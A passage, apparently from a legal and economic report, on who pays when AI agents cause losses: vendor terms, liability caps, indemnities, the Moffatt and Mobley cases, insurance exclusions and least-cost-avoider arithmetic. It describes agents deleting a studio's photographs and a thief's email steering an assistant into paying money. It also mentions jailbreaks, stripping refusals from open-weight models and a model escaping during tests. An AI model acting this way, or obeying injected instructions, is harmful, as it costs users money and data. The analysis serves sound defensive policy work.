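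The car rental businesses were in a weaker position than PocketOS. They lost access to their bookings because of an agent they hadn't chosen, on a platform they may never have heard of. Such a business suffers mostly pure economic loss, so it would look first to its contract with PocketOS. PocketOS would in turn look to its agreements with Cursor and Railway.

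## Contract and insurance: who has agreed to carry the loss

Companies such as Cursor, Railway and PocketOS usually sell on standard terms they wrote themselves, which shift losses towards the buyer. In a disclaimer, the seller declines to promise that the product will work properly. A cap sets the most the seller will pay for a loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss, usually what that person owes to an outsider who has sued them. Some terms also require the customer to supervise the agent, so a customer who fails to notice the agent's mistake can be in breach of contract.

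### What customers agree to

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) use the term "Actions" for what Claude does on a user's behalf, such as operating software. The user is responsible for all Actions, accepts that they may not "operate as you intended", and agrees not to rely on them without checking. These are the US company's terms, and Anthropic's Irish subsidiary has its own consumer contract.

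OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, are more specific about money. Users of its agent features are responsible for what the agents do and for "transactions made on your behalf". They must set limits, supervise in proportion to the possible consequences, watch their accounts, and promptly report errors to their bank. The clause doesn't address payments ordered by a thief, which a consumer could argue were never made on her behalf.

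OpenAI's instruction to contact the bank may not help her much. Banks in the EU and the US must normally refund payments that a customer didn't authorise, but she gave the assistant her login. Under US rules, if a customer gives a person access to her account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until she tells the bank they no longer are. It is unclear whether software counts as a "person" under this rule. A European bank might argue that she consented to the payment, or was grossly negligent in sharing her login.

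| Terms | Bypassing safeguards | Responsibility for the agent | Cap on what the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | Forbidden | The user, for all Actions | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, consumer | Forbidden | The user, who must also supervise | Twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, business | Subject to its usage policy | The customer, who decides when a human should review the output | Twelve months' fees |
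| OpenAI, business (May 2025 version) | Forbidden | The customer, for all activity under its account | Twelve months' payments |

The figure for OpenAI's consumer liability cap comes from ConductAtlas, an archive of online terms. ConductAtlas also lists a cap of twelve months' fees for Cohere, another model provider.

Other companies use similar terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as of November 2025. All six made users liable for both what they typed and what the model produced, and all except Google's explicitly banned jailbreaking. The researchers object that users can't fulfil this responsibility, because the company controls the model, its hidden instructions and its filters, while users can only change their requests.

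A ban on jailbreaking lets the company close the user's account, but it doesn't automatically defeat a claim for compensation. In *Raine*, OpenAI relies on rules that Adam Raine allegedly broke. He was 16, and California lets minors, or their heirs if they die, cancel most contracts. His parents are also suing for their own loss, and they may never have agreed to the terms. OpenAI can still use the rules as evidence on fault and causation, to show that it warned users and that he misused the product.

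### Indemnities and disabled safeguards

OpenAI promises to cover its business customers if a third party claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, such as a copyright. The promise doesn't apply if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filtering or safety features. A jailbreak by either would probably count, and "ignored" might extend to an employee who clicks past a warning. In a prompt injection, the customer left the filter on and an attacker got past it, so this exclusion shouldn't apply.

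Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain a similar indemnity that doesn't mention safety features. It covers only paid use that complies with the terms, and it excludes claims arising from the customer's own breach. Since the terms incorporate the company's usage policy, a customer who violates that policy by jailbreaking the model would probably lose the indemnity too.

Neither indemnity would pay for deleted photographs or stolen money, even with every safeguard switched on, because both are limited to intellectual property. OpenAI also excludes beta features from its indemnities, and companies often release new agent features in beta.

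Customers promise more in return. Under the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI could require a customer to cover outsiders' claims related to any application the customer had built on its models, even if the customer had done nothing wrong. The liability cap didn't apply to this promise. If the consumer used joint and several liability to recover everything from the model provider, the provider could use a contract like this to try to pass the whole bill to the agent vendor, whatever share a court would have assigned to each company.

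The same agreement forbade customers from bypassing "safety mitigations". A customer who did so lost its protection against claims by OpenAI for indirect losses, such as lost profits. OpenAI replaced that version on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that in August the agreement still excluded liability for indirect losses on both sides.

Anthropic's business customers must cover outsiders' claims against Anthropic that relate to the customers' "Inputs", meaning whatever they or their users submit to the model. The thief's email arguably becomes an input when the vendor's software passes it to the model for sorting. If so, the vendor has agreed to pay for claims that result from a prompt injection, except to the extent that the claims arise from Anthropic's own breach or violation of the law.

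### €360 against a loss of €5,500

Suppose the photography studio pays €30 a month for its assistant, under terms that cap the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees. The studio can recover at most €360 of its €5,500 loss and must bear the other €5,140. If it subscribed only two months before the attack and the cap counts only fees already paid, it can recover at most €60.

The cap matters only if the studio can show that the vendor broke a promise, which is difficult if the vendor sold the assistant "as is". OpenAI's May 2025 agreement promised that its services would broadly match their documentation. A similar promise would help the studio if the vendor's documentation described the payment check that failed. The vendor might also exclude indirect losses. Anthropic's business terms count lost data as an indirect loss, so a vendor with the same wording could dispute the €1,500 for the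 photographs. The stolen €4,000 would use up the cap even without the photographs.

A liability cap based on fees has little to do with how much harm an agent can cause. An assistant that only drafts letters and one that can empty a bank account might both cost €30 a month. The formula is much less of a problem for a large buyer. If the vendor with 100,000 customers pays its model provider €7 million a year, a cap of twelve months' fees exceeds the €2.75 million its customers lose to attacks. The vendor's main difficulty would be proving that the provider had broken any promise.

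Caps at this level predate AI agents. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) found that the usual cap in technology contracts was twelve months' fees or somewhat more, with many near the lower end. Over 32% of negotiated agreements also had a second, usually higher, cap for particular claims, but only about 6% of vendors' standard forms did, and a two-person studio normally gets the standard form. Even a cap of 15 times its annual fees would leave the studio €100 short.

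*Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, by Mack, reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability and only 17% give warranties of regulatory compliance. The data come from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. The 88% mostly reflects normal software practice, since the figure for ordinary online software is 81%, though lawyers often cite both AI figures to show that AI contracts are unusually one-sided. Mack doesn't say how many AI contracts were in the sample.

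In Mack's article, 17% of AI contracts warrant that the product will match its documentation, against 42% for ordinary online software. The share that commit to obeying all applicable laws is also 17%, against 36%. Those gaps are better evidence that AI vendors promise less. Loring and Sevener (2025), in *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze*, repeat the 88% figure and add that the caps often limit damages to monthly subscription fees, a claim that isn't in Mack's article. The published terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere base their caps on fees over longer periods.

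### Clauses that courts won't enforce

A contract between a vendor and its customer can't take away an outsider's rights. Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, says this of consumers and regulators who aren't party to the contract, and it is equally true of the customer bumped from the Australian fitness class. Outsiders still need a legal basis for suing, such as negligence, but a vendor that works closely with its customer may owe them a duty of care. IAPP's *Third party liability and product liability for AI systems* gives the example of a data breach at Marriott. Accenture had long helped run the compromised security systems, which was a significant factor in a ruling against it.

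An indemnity can require a user to pay for a claim brought by someone else. Anthropic's US consumer terms require users to cover claims arising from their use of Claude's Actions. If an agent used under those terms deleted photographs belonging to the user's sister, and she sued Anthropic and won, Anthropic could ask the user to reimburse it.

In the EU, a company can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person under the Product Liability Directive. If the consumer proves that a defect in the assistant destroyed her photographs, she can claim the full €1,500 regardless of the contract's terms. The stolen €4,000 probably falls outside the directive, so she needs another legal basis for avoiding the cap on that loss.

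Under Article 3(1) of the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term that the consumer didn't individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, such as those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the seller performs badly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that AI companies' disclaimers and the clauses that assign liability to users are potentially unfair. Only a court can decide whether a term in a particular contract is unfair. Companies can point out that many of their clauses apply only as far as the law permits, but the researchers reply that consumers can't be expected to work out what the law permits.

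If a court finds a cap unfair, it generally has to strike out the whole clause. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts can't rewrite an unfair term into a reasonable one, because sellers would then risk nothing by starting with an extreme version. A vendor that sets a €100 cap could therefore end up with no cap, even though a higher cap might have survived. Even without the cap, the consumer still has to show that the vendor broke the contract and that national law compensates the loss.

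EU law also limits a vendor's freedom to switch off a safeguard. All six services that Pandit and colleagues studied reserved the right to make changes without notice. The annex lists changes made without a valid reason as potentially unfair. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 requires a valid reason, stated in the contract, for changes beyond those needed to keep the product working as promised. Reducing false alarms might be a valid reason to adjust the payment check, but it would be a weaker reason to remove it without telling customers.

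The studio can't use these consumer rules, but German courts also review standard terms between businesses. They often refuse to enforce a low cap on liability for gross negligence or for breach of an essential duty. A vendor can make that protection harder to use by choosing another country's law. Anthropic's terms for European businesses, for example, specify Irish law and arbitration in Dublin.

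US courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, with exceptions for serious wrongdoing. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. Under that rule, the studio might recover more than the cap if the vendor had disabled the payment check intending to harm its customers, or perhaps knowing that harm was almost certain, but not if one malicious email got past a reasonably good classifier.

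### *Moffatt*: answering to one's own customers

The studio's customers also won't be satisfied if it just blames its software supplier. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the best-known example of a business trying to avoid responsibility for its own AI system. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It told him that he could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. But Air Canada didn't accept applications after travel, as stated on another page of its website.

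The British Columbia tribunal that heard the case found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. It saw no reason Moffatt should have known to trust one part of the website and not another. Air Canada cited its contractual terms but didn't supply a copy of the relevant part. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

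*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision and doesn't bind other courts. It is still useful to people who have lost only money, because courts are usually reluctant to compensate pure economic loss but make an established exception for negligent misrepresentation. The exception depends on a false statement, so it is a better fit for an assistant that wrongly tells a client her pictures are safe than for one that silently deletes them.

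The clients could sue the studio for breach of contract if it had promised to store their portraits. The studio might have capped its liability, but unfair-terms law favours clients who are consumers. The studio could therefore owe ten families compensation while recovering no more than €360 from the vendor. PocketOS faces the same problem on a larger scale, although its customers are businesses, so a cap on its liability to them would be easier to enforce.

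### *Mobley*: reaching the vendor directly

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, people who say a deployer's AI system harmed them are suing the company that supplied it. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. He alleges that the software discriminated based on race, age and disability.

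Workday wasn't the employer, and Mobley had no contract with it for the screening. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin still let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. According to Loring and Sevener, she reasoned that the employers had delegated to Workday a job their own staff traditionally did. The agent in this theory is the company, not its software, so the ruling doesn't make an AI system a legal person.

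In May 2025 the judge let the age claims go forward as a collective action, which allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the court found he had sufficiently alleged a unified policy of using Workday's system to score and screen applicants. On 22 June 2026 she also let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers'. Under California law, an agent can be directly liable for its own regulated activities.

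On 6 July the judge refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling on the federal age claims, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

The agency theory wouldn't easily help the studio's clients, because it comes from discrimination statutes that expressly cover employers' agents, and no equivalent statute covers deleted photographs. But *Mobley* shows that a vendor doing a deployer's work can face claims from people who never signed the vendor's terms. The deployer may still pay for those claims, since vendors' contracts, according to Loring and Sevener, often require customers to indemnify the vendor for discriminatory results.

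Law360 reports that on 1 June the court let Workday withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege. If agent vendors can likewise protect their prompt injection tests by putting them under their lawyers' control, US plaintiffs may have trouble obtaining the failure rates they need to prove negligence.

### What insurers cover

Insurance can pay for a loss that a contract has left with the studio, but ordinary policies are poorly suited to AI agents. *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, from the US law firm Honigman, describes new exclusions for 2026 general liability policies, introduced in 2025 by the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers. An insurer that adopts the full exclusion won't pay for bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) "arising out of" generative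 AI, which is defined broadly enough to cover most AI agents. The exclusions are optional, so two businesses with the same kind of policy may have different cover.

Some insurers have gone further in other types of policy. According to State of AI's *AI in Client-Facing Contracts*, Hamilton's professional liability exclusion removes cover for claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI. WR Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of policy, including those for directors and those for professional mistakes.

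If the studio were in the US, it would need to check several policies:

- **General liability.** The standard form doesn't treat electronic data as tangible property, so it probably wouldn't cover the clients' portraits even without an AI exclusion.
- **Cyber.** These policies concentrate on data breaches and network security. The studio has a reasonable claim for restoring files after a prompt injection, but a weaker one if the assistant deleted them unprompted, because that looks like poor performance and not an attack.
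- **Crime.** Cover for payment fraud often requires a criminal to have deceived an employee. Here the criminal deceived software.
- **Technology errors and omissions.** This covers companies that supply technology to others. The vendor may have it, but the studio only uses the technology.

Even the vendor's policy may exclude the main AI risks. Insurers have reason to be cautious. They normally rely on customers having accidents at different times, but a new prompt injection technique could hit thousands of businesses in the same week if they use the same model.

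Honigman notes that separate AI policies are emerging, though few companies have bought them. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering claims over underperforming AI tools through a product from the start-up Armilla. The product was designed to pay when a tool performed worse than the insurer had initially expected. This suits a classifier whose failure rate rises from 0.5% to 5% after an update, but it is much less useful to someone harmed by a failure while the rate is still 0.5%, because the classifier is then performing as expected.

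Honigman advises business customers to examine what a vendor's insurance covers, because an insurance certificate proves only that a policy exists. Being named as an additional insured on the vendor's policy doesn't help if that policy excludes AI. A large vendor may be able to pay without insurance. But a consumer who overcomes every disclaimer and liability cap could recover little from an uninsured start-up if 499 other customers are suing it over the same attack.

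## Prevention at least cost: the arguments for charging each party

The photography studio bears most of its €5,500 loss because it accepted the vendor's terms and had no insurance suited to AI agents, but that doesn't settle whether it should. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should, as far as justice allows, minimize the combined cost of the harm from accidents, preventing them, and running the legal system. If any one of several people could have prevented an accident, the loss should fall on whoever could have done so most cheaply, even if that person is the victim.

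Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that if people could negotiate about every possible accident in advance at no cost, they would leave prevention to whoever could do it most cheaply. Strangers can rarely negotiate this way, so a court can imitate the bargain by placing the loss on the person who would have agreed to prevent the accident.

This assumes that one party's care is enough, as Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*. With AI agents it rarely is, because the provider, the vendor and the user can each lower the risk but none of them can remove it. A rule that exempts one of them gives that party too little reason to take care. A company that never pays for accidents has no financial reason to prevent them, and a victim who is sure of full compensation has no financial reason to be careful. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana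 Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply this to the companies behind an AI system and warn that any exemption encourages underinvestment in safety.

### A vendor with a million users

Suppose a vendor has a million users. Each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a harmful bypass, and each bypass costs €2,000. Together, the users lose €2 million a year. The provider could halve the risk by retraining its model, for €300,000 a year. The vendor could cut it by 80% with payment limits and delayed deletion, for €500,000. The users could halve it by checking what the assistant is about to do, which would cost each of them €5 worth of time.

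| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €2 million | €2 million |
| Provider | €0.3 million | €1 million | €1.3 million |
| Vendor | €0.5 million | €0.4 million | €0.9 million |
| Users | €5 million | €1 million | €6 million |
| Provider and vendor | €0.8 million | €0.2 million | €1 million |

Shavell (2002) uses the same method in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, adding the cost of care to the expected losses and looking for the lowest total. The lowest total doesn't always mean the fewest accidents. Here the provider and vendor together prevent the most harm, but the total is lower with the vendor alone, because the provider would spend €300,000 to save another €200,000.

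Choosing the cheapest fix can also be a mistake. The provider's fix has the lowest price and costs slightly less per euro of losses prevented, at 30 cents against 31 for the vendor's limits. But if only one of the two acts, the vendor is the better choice, because its limits prevent much more loss.

The answer changes if the provider supplies ten vendors of this size. Its fix then costs €30,000 per vendor, and the total when both companies act falls to €0.73 million per vendor. This is a good economic reason not to exempt providers from liability, since one improvement to a widely used model protects the customers of every company that builds on it.

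Making the two companies split every loss equally could give the vendor too little incentive to prevent losses. With the provider's fix in place, each vendor's users would still lose €1 million a year. The vendor's limits would prevent €800,000 of that, but the vendor would keep only half the saving, or €400,000, which is less than the €500,000 the limits cost. It would therefore not add them, and the total cost would be €1.03 million instead of €0.73 million. In this example, the vendor would add the limits only if it bore more than 62.5% of the losses.

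Shavell shows that negligence can avoid this problem, because if only one company fails to take reasonable care, it pays for the whole loss. The vendor would therefore spend €500,000 to avoid paying €1 million. But the court would have to work out what each company should have done, which means estimating most of the numbers in the table. Under strict liability, it would need to know only how much the victim lost.

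The companies could also divide the liability themselves, since they already have a contract. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, treat the split between a model's developer and the company that offers the product mainly as a matter for contract law. That is reasonable when both companies can bargain, but a small vendor might have to accept whatever terms its provider offers.

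### What the calculation leaves out

The figures are invented, and nobody yet has reliable ones. The joint total also assumes that the two companies' measures work independently. If the retrained model mostly catches attacks that the vendor's limits would have stopped, paying for both achieves little. But at €30,000 per vendor, the provider's fix is worthwhile if it stops only 7.5% of the losses that get past the vendor. Attackers also complicate the calculation by adapting to whatever measures the companies choose.

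The calculation also assumes that victims claim compensation. Many people wouldn't sue over €2,000, and Shavell cites older estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. If only one victim in ten claims, a vendor without limits pays €200,000 a year for €2 million of harm. Spending €500,000 on limits would reduce those payments by at most €160,000. Group claims could correct this. Higher damages could too, but courts would have to award ten times the loss to restore the vendor's incentive.

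The least-cost analysis also leaves out fairness. Shavell accepts that people care about corrective justice, the idea that a wrongdoer should compensate the victim, but usually sets it aside for convenience. He also sets aside differences in wealth, on the grounds that taxes can redistribute money. But taxes won't compensate the particular household that lost its rent money to a prompt injection, so his argument is a better defence of the method than of leaving that household uncompensated.

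### The provider: one fix for every product

The argument for holding the provider liable is based on its scale. The provider trains the model that every vendor uses, and it may see the same attack succeed in many products before any single vendor notices a pattern. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, would place liability on whoever can best observe, evaluate and govern such risks at scale. Signs of this ability include control over the training data, the model's design and the systems that monitor it. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the leading labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, although companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share.

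Segal objects that courts tend to hold the most visible person liable, such as the doctor who used an AI diagnosis, even if that person had little control over the system. This is a fair criticism of how courts might apply Calabresi's principle, but the principle doesn't require that mistake. In the worked example, users are by far the most expensive choice, so the principle wouldn't make them liable.

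Some safeguards also belong in the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the examples of preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content. A provider can do this once, so that every agent builder doesn't have to attempt it separately.

The main objection is that the provider is far removed from how its model is used. The same paper acknowledges that a provider can't fully anticipate risks that arise only when somebody combines its model with particular tools and permissions. One vendor might use the model to draft letters and another might let it move money, so the same failure rate causes very different losses. If the provider paid for all of them, it would have to raise its prices, and vendors with sensible payment limits would subsidise vendors without any. The provider's share should therefore depend on what it controls. It has a weak excuse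 if an update made the model easier to deceive, or if it failed to tell vendors about a limitation they couldn't have discovered.

### The vendor: control over the product

The vendor decides what the assistant can do without asking, and it can change that for every user with one update. It also sets the price, so it can spread the cost of safety across all its customers. In the worked example, the vendor's limits on the assistant cost 50 cents per user and save each user an average of €1.60.

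Competition alone might not persuade the vendor to add safeguards against bypasses. According to Shavell, firms have good reason to make products safer even without liability if buyers can see how risky each product is. But a buyer who thinks bypasses never happen will see little reason to pay 50 cents more for the safer assistant, or to pay for a warranty against bypasses. Liability corrects this by making the risk part of the vendor's own costs.

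The difficulty with charging vendors is that many are small. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that the organisations that adapt models for the settings where harm occurs often have less technical capability than the models' developers. They may also have less money. A start-up worth €400,000 can lose at most €400,000, however many customers it harms, so it has no financial reason to spend €500,000 on prevention.

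Shavell discusses the remedy of holding a second party liable if it has some control over the one that can't pay. A provider that might have to pay for losses a start-up causes could refuse to supply any vendor whose agent pays strangers without confirmation. This would make agents safer, but it would also give a few large providers a reason to turn away small customers, including careful ones. A law requiring every vendor to hold a minimum amount of money would also keep out small firms whose products do more good than harm.

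### The deployer: choosing software instead of staff

A business that deploys an agent knows things the vendor doesn't. The photography studio knows which pictures are irreplaceable, and it can keep separate copies. The studio also profits from the agent's work. Nguyen and colleagues compare deployers with employers, who pay for their employees' wrongs. If a business must pay when an employee deletes a client's files but not when an agent does, it can escape liability by replacing the employee with an agent.

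However, employers can interview, train and watch their staff, while the studio has no access to the model's workings. It also can't learn much from experience, because bypasses are so rare. An assistant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bypass each year and one ten times worse would both normally run for decades without an incident. The studio can't choose the safer product unless somebody publishes the failure rates.

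This suggests charging deployers for choices they can understand, such as giving an agent access to the only copy of a client's portraits. It also makes sense for the studio's clients to claim from the studio, because they chose the studio and may not know which software it uses. But the studio then needs a realistic way to recover the vendor's share, which a liability cap of €360 doesn't provide.

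### The user: a client who can't watch the work

The consumer chose to give the assistant her bank login and enjoys the time it saves. If the law compensated her for every loss, she might connect all her accounts without considering the risk. It is reasonable to make her bear some of the loss if she carelessly failed to take an easy precaution.

Supervising the agent by checking everything costs her €5 a year and saves her €1 on average, or only 20 cents once the vendor has added its limits. A rule holding her liable for not checking would mostly leave her with the loss without changing her behaviour. Yao compares a user in her position with the client of an independent contractor. The client sets the goal but not the method, and generally isn't liable for the contractor's wrongs. If the agent chooses a harmful method, responsibility should move towards the developer or deployer that gave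 it the freedom to do so.

The comparison isn't perfect, because an AI agent, unlike a human contractor, can't be sued. But it supports Yao's view that one general permission shouldn't settle who is liable, especially since a permission screen at installation does little once an agent has been acting for a long time.

### Models that anyone can modify

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, are harder to fit into this scheme because once the provider publishes them, it can't update people's copies or see how they are used.

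If a vendor builds an email assistant on an open-weight model and a thief deceives the assistant, the vendor is the natural party to hold liable, because it chose the model and can add its own limits. It may even be better placed to prevent the harm than a vendor that rents a model, since it can examine and retrain its own copy.

Suppose somebody removes the refusals from a published model and uses it to break into strangers' computers. That person is the most to blame, but the victims may never find him. The publisher is easier to find, probably has more money, and knew that somebody would try this. But its main chance to prevent the harm was the decision to publish, so holding it liable can influence little except that decision and how hard it makes the refusals to remove.

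The strength of the moral case therefore depends on how much harm the release made possible and what the publisher knew. A small model that sorts email gives a criminal almost no help. A company is much harder to excuse if it tested its model without refusals, found that the model could break into well-defended systems, and published it anyway. The company could reasonably reply that criminals already had an equally capable model, in which case its release may have made little difference. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability is especially strong here, because the company receives almost none of the benefit when researchers and small businesses use its model for free.

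*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an AI agent's maker may be a scattered group of programmers with no central organisation, none of whom knows much about how the agent will be used. Holding them liable would do little for the victim. She would have to claim against whoever ran or hosted the agent, provided they had some means of preventing the harm.

### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

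Calabresi's principle can conflict with ordinary moral judgement. Suppose Hugging Face could have blocked OpenAI's agents for €10,000, while OpenAI would have needed €1 million to contain them. Under the principle, Hugging Face should bear the loss. Most people would reject that, because OpenAI created the danger, ran the tests and was better placed to know what its models could do. Control and knowledge seem to matter in themselves, as well as being evidence of what prevention would cost.

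*The Domain of Torts* argues that courts can have different aims in different disputes. In some they pursue fairness between the parties, and in others they weigh the victims' safety against the public benefits of a risky activity. On this view, a court might be more willing to consider costs and benefits in a case about software that protects hospitals than in one about a tool for paying household bills.

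Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented AI accidents, one of which involved lost business data. The participants tended to assign more fault to a party that had helped cause the harm and had a duty and the ability to prevent it. Among parties who had caused harm unintentionally, the one with more of these features received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random. Ordinary judgement is therefore fairly close to a rule based on control, though it may be less reliable about companies far from the accident. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier research in which, when everyone involved was human, people tended to see whoever was closer to the outcome as more of a cause. If juries think the same way about AI accidents,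 they may blame the person closest to the harm and overlook a cheap fix to the model.

A deeper worry is that nobody may be responsible. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) traces the idea of a "responsibility gap" to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued that no human can be responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour nobody could have predicted. Other philosophers have since extended the argument to autonomous weapons and distinguished several kinds of gap.

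For a household assistant, most of the gap disappears because the vendor can foresee about 1,000 bypasses a year, even if it can't foresee each one. If it sold the assistant without payment limits, people can blame it for that decision. The gap remains only for the roughly 100 bypasses that still happen after the provider and vendor have taken every worthwhile precaution. In each of those cases, someone loses €2,000 even though nobody did anything wrong.

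Goetze, whose work is also discussed in *The Accountability Horizon*, argues that people can bear vicarious responsibility for a system they are closely involved with. A dog owner may feel obliged to pay for a shoe her dog chewed even if she was careful, and a vendor could accept a similar obligation. But compensation may not satisfy everyone. Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but there is no suitable person to punish.

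They may choose the wrong person. In the experiment, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system itself in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the system couldn't legally bear fault, so these participants had to reassign its share. In 73% of those judgements, at least part of it went to the victim or the user instead of the company that ran the system. Some of that shift just kept the human parties' shares in proportion, but in 27% of judgements the victim or user received more than a proportional split would have given them. One participant raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% while reducing the company's. If a jury did that to the consumer, the extra 15 percentage points would cost her €825 of her €5,500.

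Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would help a victim when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay, because she could collect from the company instead. It wouldn't restore the part of her compensation she loses when jurors shift blame to her.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) supports following an action along the chain of companies and giving each the share of responsibility it can bear. It would also include the people whose judgement went into the model. This is persuasive as a description of where a model's behaviour comes from, but it has a weakness as a way of allocating losses, because dividing a bill among thousands of contributors, each with almost no control, would change nobody's behaviour.

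### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

The 100 unavoidable bypasses cost €200,000 a year. If the victims bear that loss, 100 people lose €2,000 each, whereas if the vendor bears it and raises its price, each user pays 20 cents more. Justice Traynor of California's Supreme Court argued for strict product liability in *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944) on the ground that a manufacturer can insure the risk and spread the cost among the public.

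The liable party must be able to pay, but a start-up worth €400,000 has little reason to insure against €2 million of losses, because most of the premium would cover harm that the start-up could otherwise leave to the victims. Compulsory insurance solves that problem. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, would require providers of high-risk agents to have insurance or post a bond.

Whether this also makes agents safer depends on how well insurers can tell careful vendors from careless ones. In the worked example, ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would be €2 million without the vendor's limits and €400,000 with them, so the vendor would save €1.6 million in premiums by spending €500,000 on the limits. But if insurers can't tell the difference, they must charge both kinds of vendor the same. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can then weaken the incentive to take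 care, because the insurer pays for the accident either way.

Mukherjee and Chang are optimistic about insurance because insurers selling cover against cyberattacks learned to reward specific security controls. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that insurers and their customers in the same market sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Compulsory insurance would work better alongside a duty to report failures, because insurers could then base premiums on what goes wrong.

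Critics usually object that strict liability would deter useful products. Schäfer and Schönenberger report that very high liability premiums have driven many manufacturers out of their markets. Krook adds that researchers are already trying to prevent jailbreaks, so the threat of liability might not improve safety much. Mukherjee and Chang reply that unclear law and public distrust after major failures discourage innovation more than clear standards do.

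The fear seems exaggerated for the household assistant. If both companies take precautions and the vendor pays for every remaining loss, safety costs 73 cents per user per year. Customers who would leave over that amount get little value from the product. The fear is more justified for agents that handle large sums. If the average loss were €200,000, the same precautions would leave a cost of about €20.50 per user, and one week of heavy losses could bankrupt a vendor without enough insurance.

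The case for charging the developer is strongest for disasters that no insurer could cover in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) restates a proposal to make developers' liability strict, limited and exclusive for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. The limit keeps the risk insurable, but somebody else must bear any loss above it. Exclusive liability means that only the developer pays, even if others might have prevented the accident. That would be a mistake for an email assistant, whose vendor can prevent most of the harm. Exclusive liability is easier to defend when a model escapes during its developer's own tests, before any vendor, deployer or user has had control over it.

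## Secure by design: pledges and software liability proposals

In the worked example, the vendor's payment limits and delayed deletion prevented most of the harm for 50 cents per user. Secure by design is the principle that software makers should build in such protections without being asked. CISA and agencies from several other countries set it out in 2023. Under this principle, the maker should take responsibility for the product's security, so a vendor shouldn't sell an assistant that can empty a bank account and rely on customers to prevent it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes much of this compulsory, but in the United States it is still mostly a voluntary pledge.

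### CISA's seven goals

In May 2024 CISA invited makers of business software to sign a Secure by Design pledge. CISA announced 68 signatories at the launch, including AWS, IBM and Microsoft, according to ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA’s Secure by Design Pledge*. Makers of consumer software could sign too, as Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Promotes Secure by Design Principles with Industry Pledge* notes. Each company promised to work towards seven goals and show measurable progress within a year:

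1. Get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to the password.
2. Reduce the use of default passwords.
3. Make at least one entire class of vulnerability much rarer.
4. Get more customers to install security updates.
5. Publish a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws.
6. Publish prompt and accurate records of vulnerabilities.
7. Make it easier for customers to find evidence of a break-in.

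Some signatories have reported solid results. AWS began requiring a second login step for its customers' most powerful accounts. Google reported that memory-safety errors, a common kind of programming mistake, fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. But Google had started that work years before it signed, so the pledge explains little of the drop. Signatories also report their own results, and a company can show progress from a very poor starting point.

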